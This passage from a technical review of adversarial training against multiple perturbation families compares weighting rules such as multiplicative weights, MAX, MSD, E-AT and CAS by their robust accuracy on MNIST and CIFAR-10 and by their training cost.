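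Multiplicative weights raise the mean to 91.4% and cut the spread to 9.6. This is still poor for MNIST. The MSD network of Maini and colleagues had 98.3% natural accuracy after training on three norms, though with a smaller l-infinity radius. Some of the gap in union accuracy between the methods may therefore reflect how often training fails rather than how well a successful run balances the families. Publishing each run's result would help distinguish these explanations.

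Round robin and greedy do worst on MNIST against l2, with pixel l2 accuracies of 10.2% and 22.5%, compared with 71.8% for multiplicative weights. The l2 ball is not redundant at the MNIST radii, so training on the other families does not protect a network that has trained too little on l2. Multiplicative weights also remains ahead with restarts, which lower its union accuracy to 28.1% and that of the other two methods to below 4%.

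### Cost compared with a specialist

Training on six families takes only slightly longer than training on one. The times below are in hours, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Pixel l-infinity only | DCT l-infinity only | Round robin | Greedy | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.66 | 7.06 | 10.61 | 8.70 | 9.51 |
| MNIST | 2.25 | 2.09 | 3.36 | 2.67 | 2.90 |

On CIFAR-10, training with multiplicative weights takes 24% longer than training the pixel specialist. Each mini-batch gets one attack regardless of the number of families, but an l1 attack takes 20 steps and the others take 10. Round robin uses l1 for a third of its batches, which helps explain why it is the slowest.

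Only the validation step needs more computation as families are added. If validation uses the training attacks, each round takes 80 gradient calculations for each of the 5,000 validation images. That adds up to 16 million over the CIFAR-10 run, compared with roughly 100 to 130 million for training. By a similar count, MAX would need about 56 hours to train on all six families for 200 epochs.

The time saved is the main argument for this method over MAX, because the paper does not compare their accuracies. Awasthi and colleagues left out Tramèr and Boneh's methods, arguing that they do not scale to many attacks. That objection is fair for hundreds of families, but six are manageable. MAX would be a useful comparison because it targets the union directly, and MSD would be another.

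The jointly trained CIFAR-10 network is moderately less robust than each specialist against the attacks that specialist was trained on. Assuming the same radii, it is 4.9 points behind the pixel specialist against pixel l-infinity and 9.7 points behind the DCT specialist against DCT l-infinity. But it is 15.0 points ahead of the pixel specialist against DCT l-infinity and 27.3 points ahead of the DCT specialist against pixel l-infinity. Its natural accuracy of 80.7% is about the same as the pixel specialist's and nearly six points above the DCT specialist's. Its minimum robust accuracy over the two l-infinity families is 39.1%, compared with 34.5% from choosing a specialist at random.

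### Other rules for weighting the families

Learned weights for attack types predate this method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, choose separate weights for every image. If ℓᵢ is the image's loss under attack i, the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_iw_i\ell_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i\Big(w_i-\frac1k\Big)^2.$$

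As γ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the most damaging attack, which gives MAX. A very large γ makes the weights equal, which gives AVG. The objective therefore lies between average and union accuracy. For losses of 1.2 and 0.8, γ = 4 gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the multiplicative update in the earlier example. But these weights depend on one image's current losses, whereas the multiplicative weights depend on the whole validation set over all rounds. The trainer still has to run every attack on every image.

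In the team's MNIST test with l-infinity and l2 attacks, a small fully connected network reached 73.4% accuracy under the worse attack for each image with learned weights, and 72.2% with equal weights. A small convolutional network reached 84.8% and 84.3%, respectively. Adding a term that makes the directions of the two attacks differ more raised all four results and shrank the gaps between learned and equal weights to less than 0.2 points.

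Xiao and colleagues weight the families the opposite way, giving a larger step to the family with the lower loss. They multiply each family's ordinary step by the mean loss over all families, then divide by that family's own loss. For losses of 1.2 and 0.8, the multipliers are 0.83 and 1.25. They reason that the loss surface is probably less smooth where the loss is high, so large steps are riskier there. Since ∇F/F is the gradient of ln F, where F is a family's loss, the rule in effect lowers the average logarithm of the losses, so halving a small loss counts as much as halving a large one.

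This rule targets average accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 59.2% over the three pixel norms, compared with 56.9% for AVG and 57.5% for MSD. Its union accuracy was 46.1%, higher than AVG's 43.3% even though the rule takes smaller steps for the hardest family, but slightly lower than MSD's 47.0%. These figures need a stronger test, because some of the l1 and union results cannot be right. The CIFAR-10 l-infinity specialist has a union accuracy of 40.1% but an accuracy of 17.2% against l1 attacks, and the CIFAR-100 l1 specialist is more accurate under l1 attack than on unperturbed images.

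Croce and Hein's E-AT is closer to multiplicative weights, but it restarts its running averages of the training errors each epoch. So a family with 60% error never becomes thousands of times as likely to be chosen as one with 40%, however long training lasts, and the method reacts quickly when the error on a neglected norm rises.

All the rules that follow the highest loss or error share a weakness. If a family's radius is so large that no network can resist it, its loss stays high and it keeps taking batches from families where training could help. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, reward progress instead. Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), tracks how fast the logarithm of each attack's loss has been falling. It also gives each attack credit or blame for changes in the other attacks' losses, in proportion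 to how often training used it in between. If R_v is the resulting reward for attack v, and N_v is the number of times training has used it, its score is

$$e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_jN_j}{N_v}},$$

and, with equal importance weights, CAS draws attacks in proportion to their scores. The second term stops it from abandoning an attack. After 1,000 draws, it adds 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times.

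The team designed CAS for fine-tuning on 21 attacks, including the three pixel norms, fog, blur and JPEG distortion. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned an l-infinity specialist for three epochs on each attack in turn. Training on pixel norms generally improved robustness to the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to the pixel norms. Summed over the attacks, the losses outweighed the gains. They report that CAS gives better overall robustness than its baselines, which include SAT and E-AT, with little computation. The 21 attacks do not include l1 or l-infinity limits on the DCT coefficients of the whole image. The other reweighting methods described here, apart from that of Awasthi and colleagues, train only on pixel norms.
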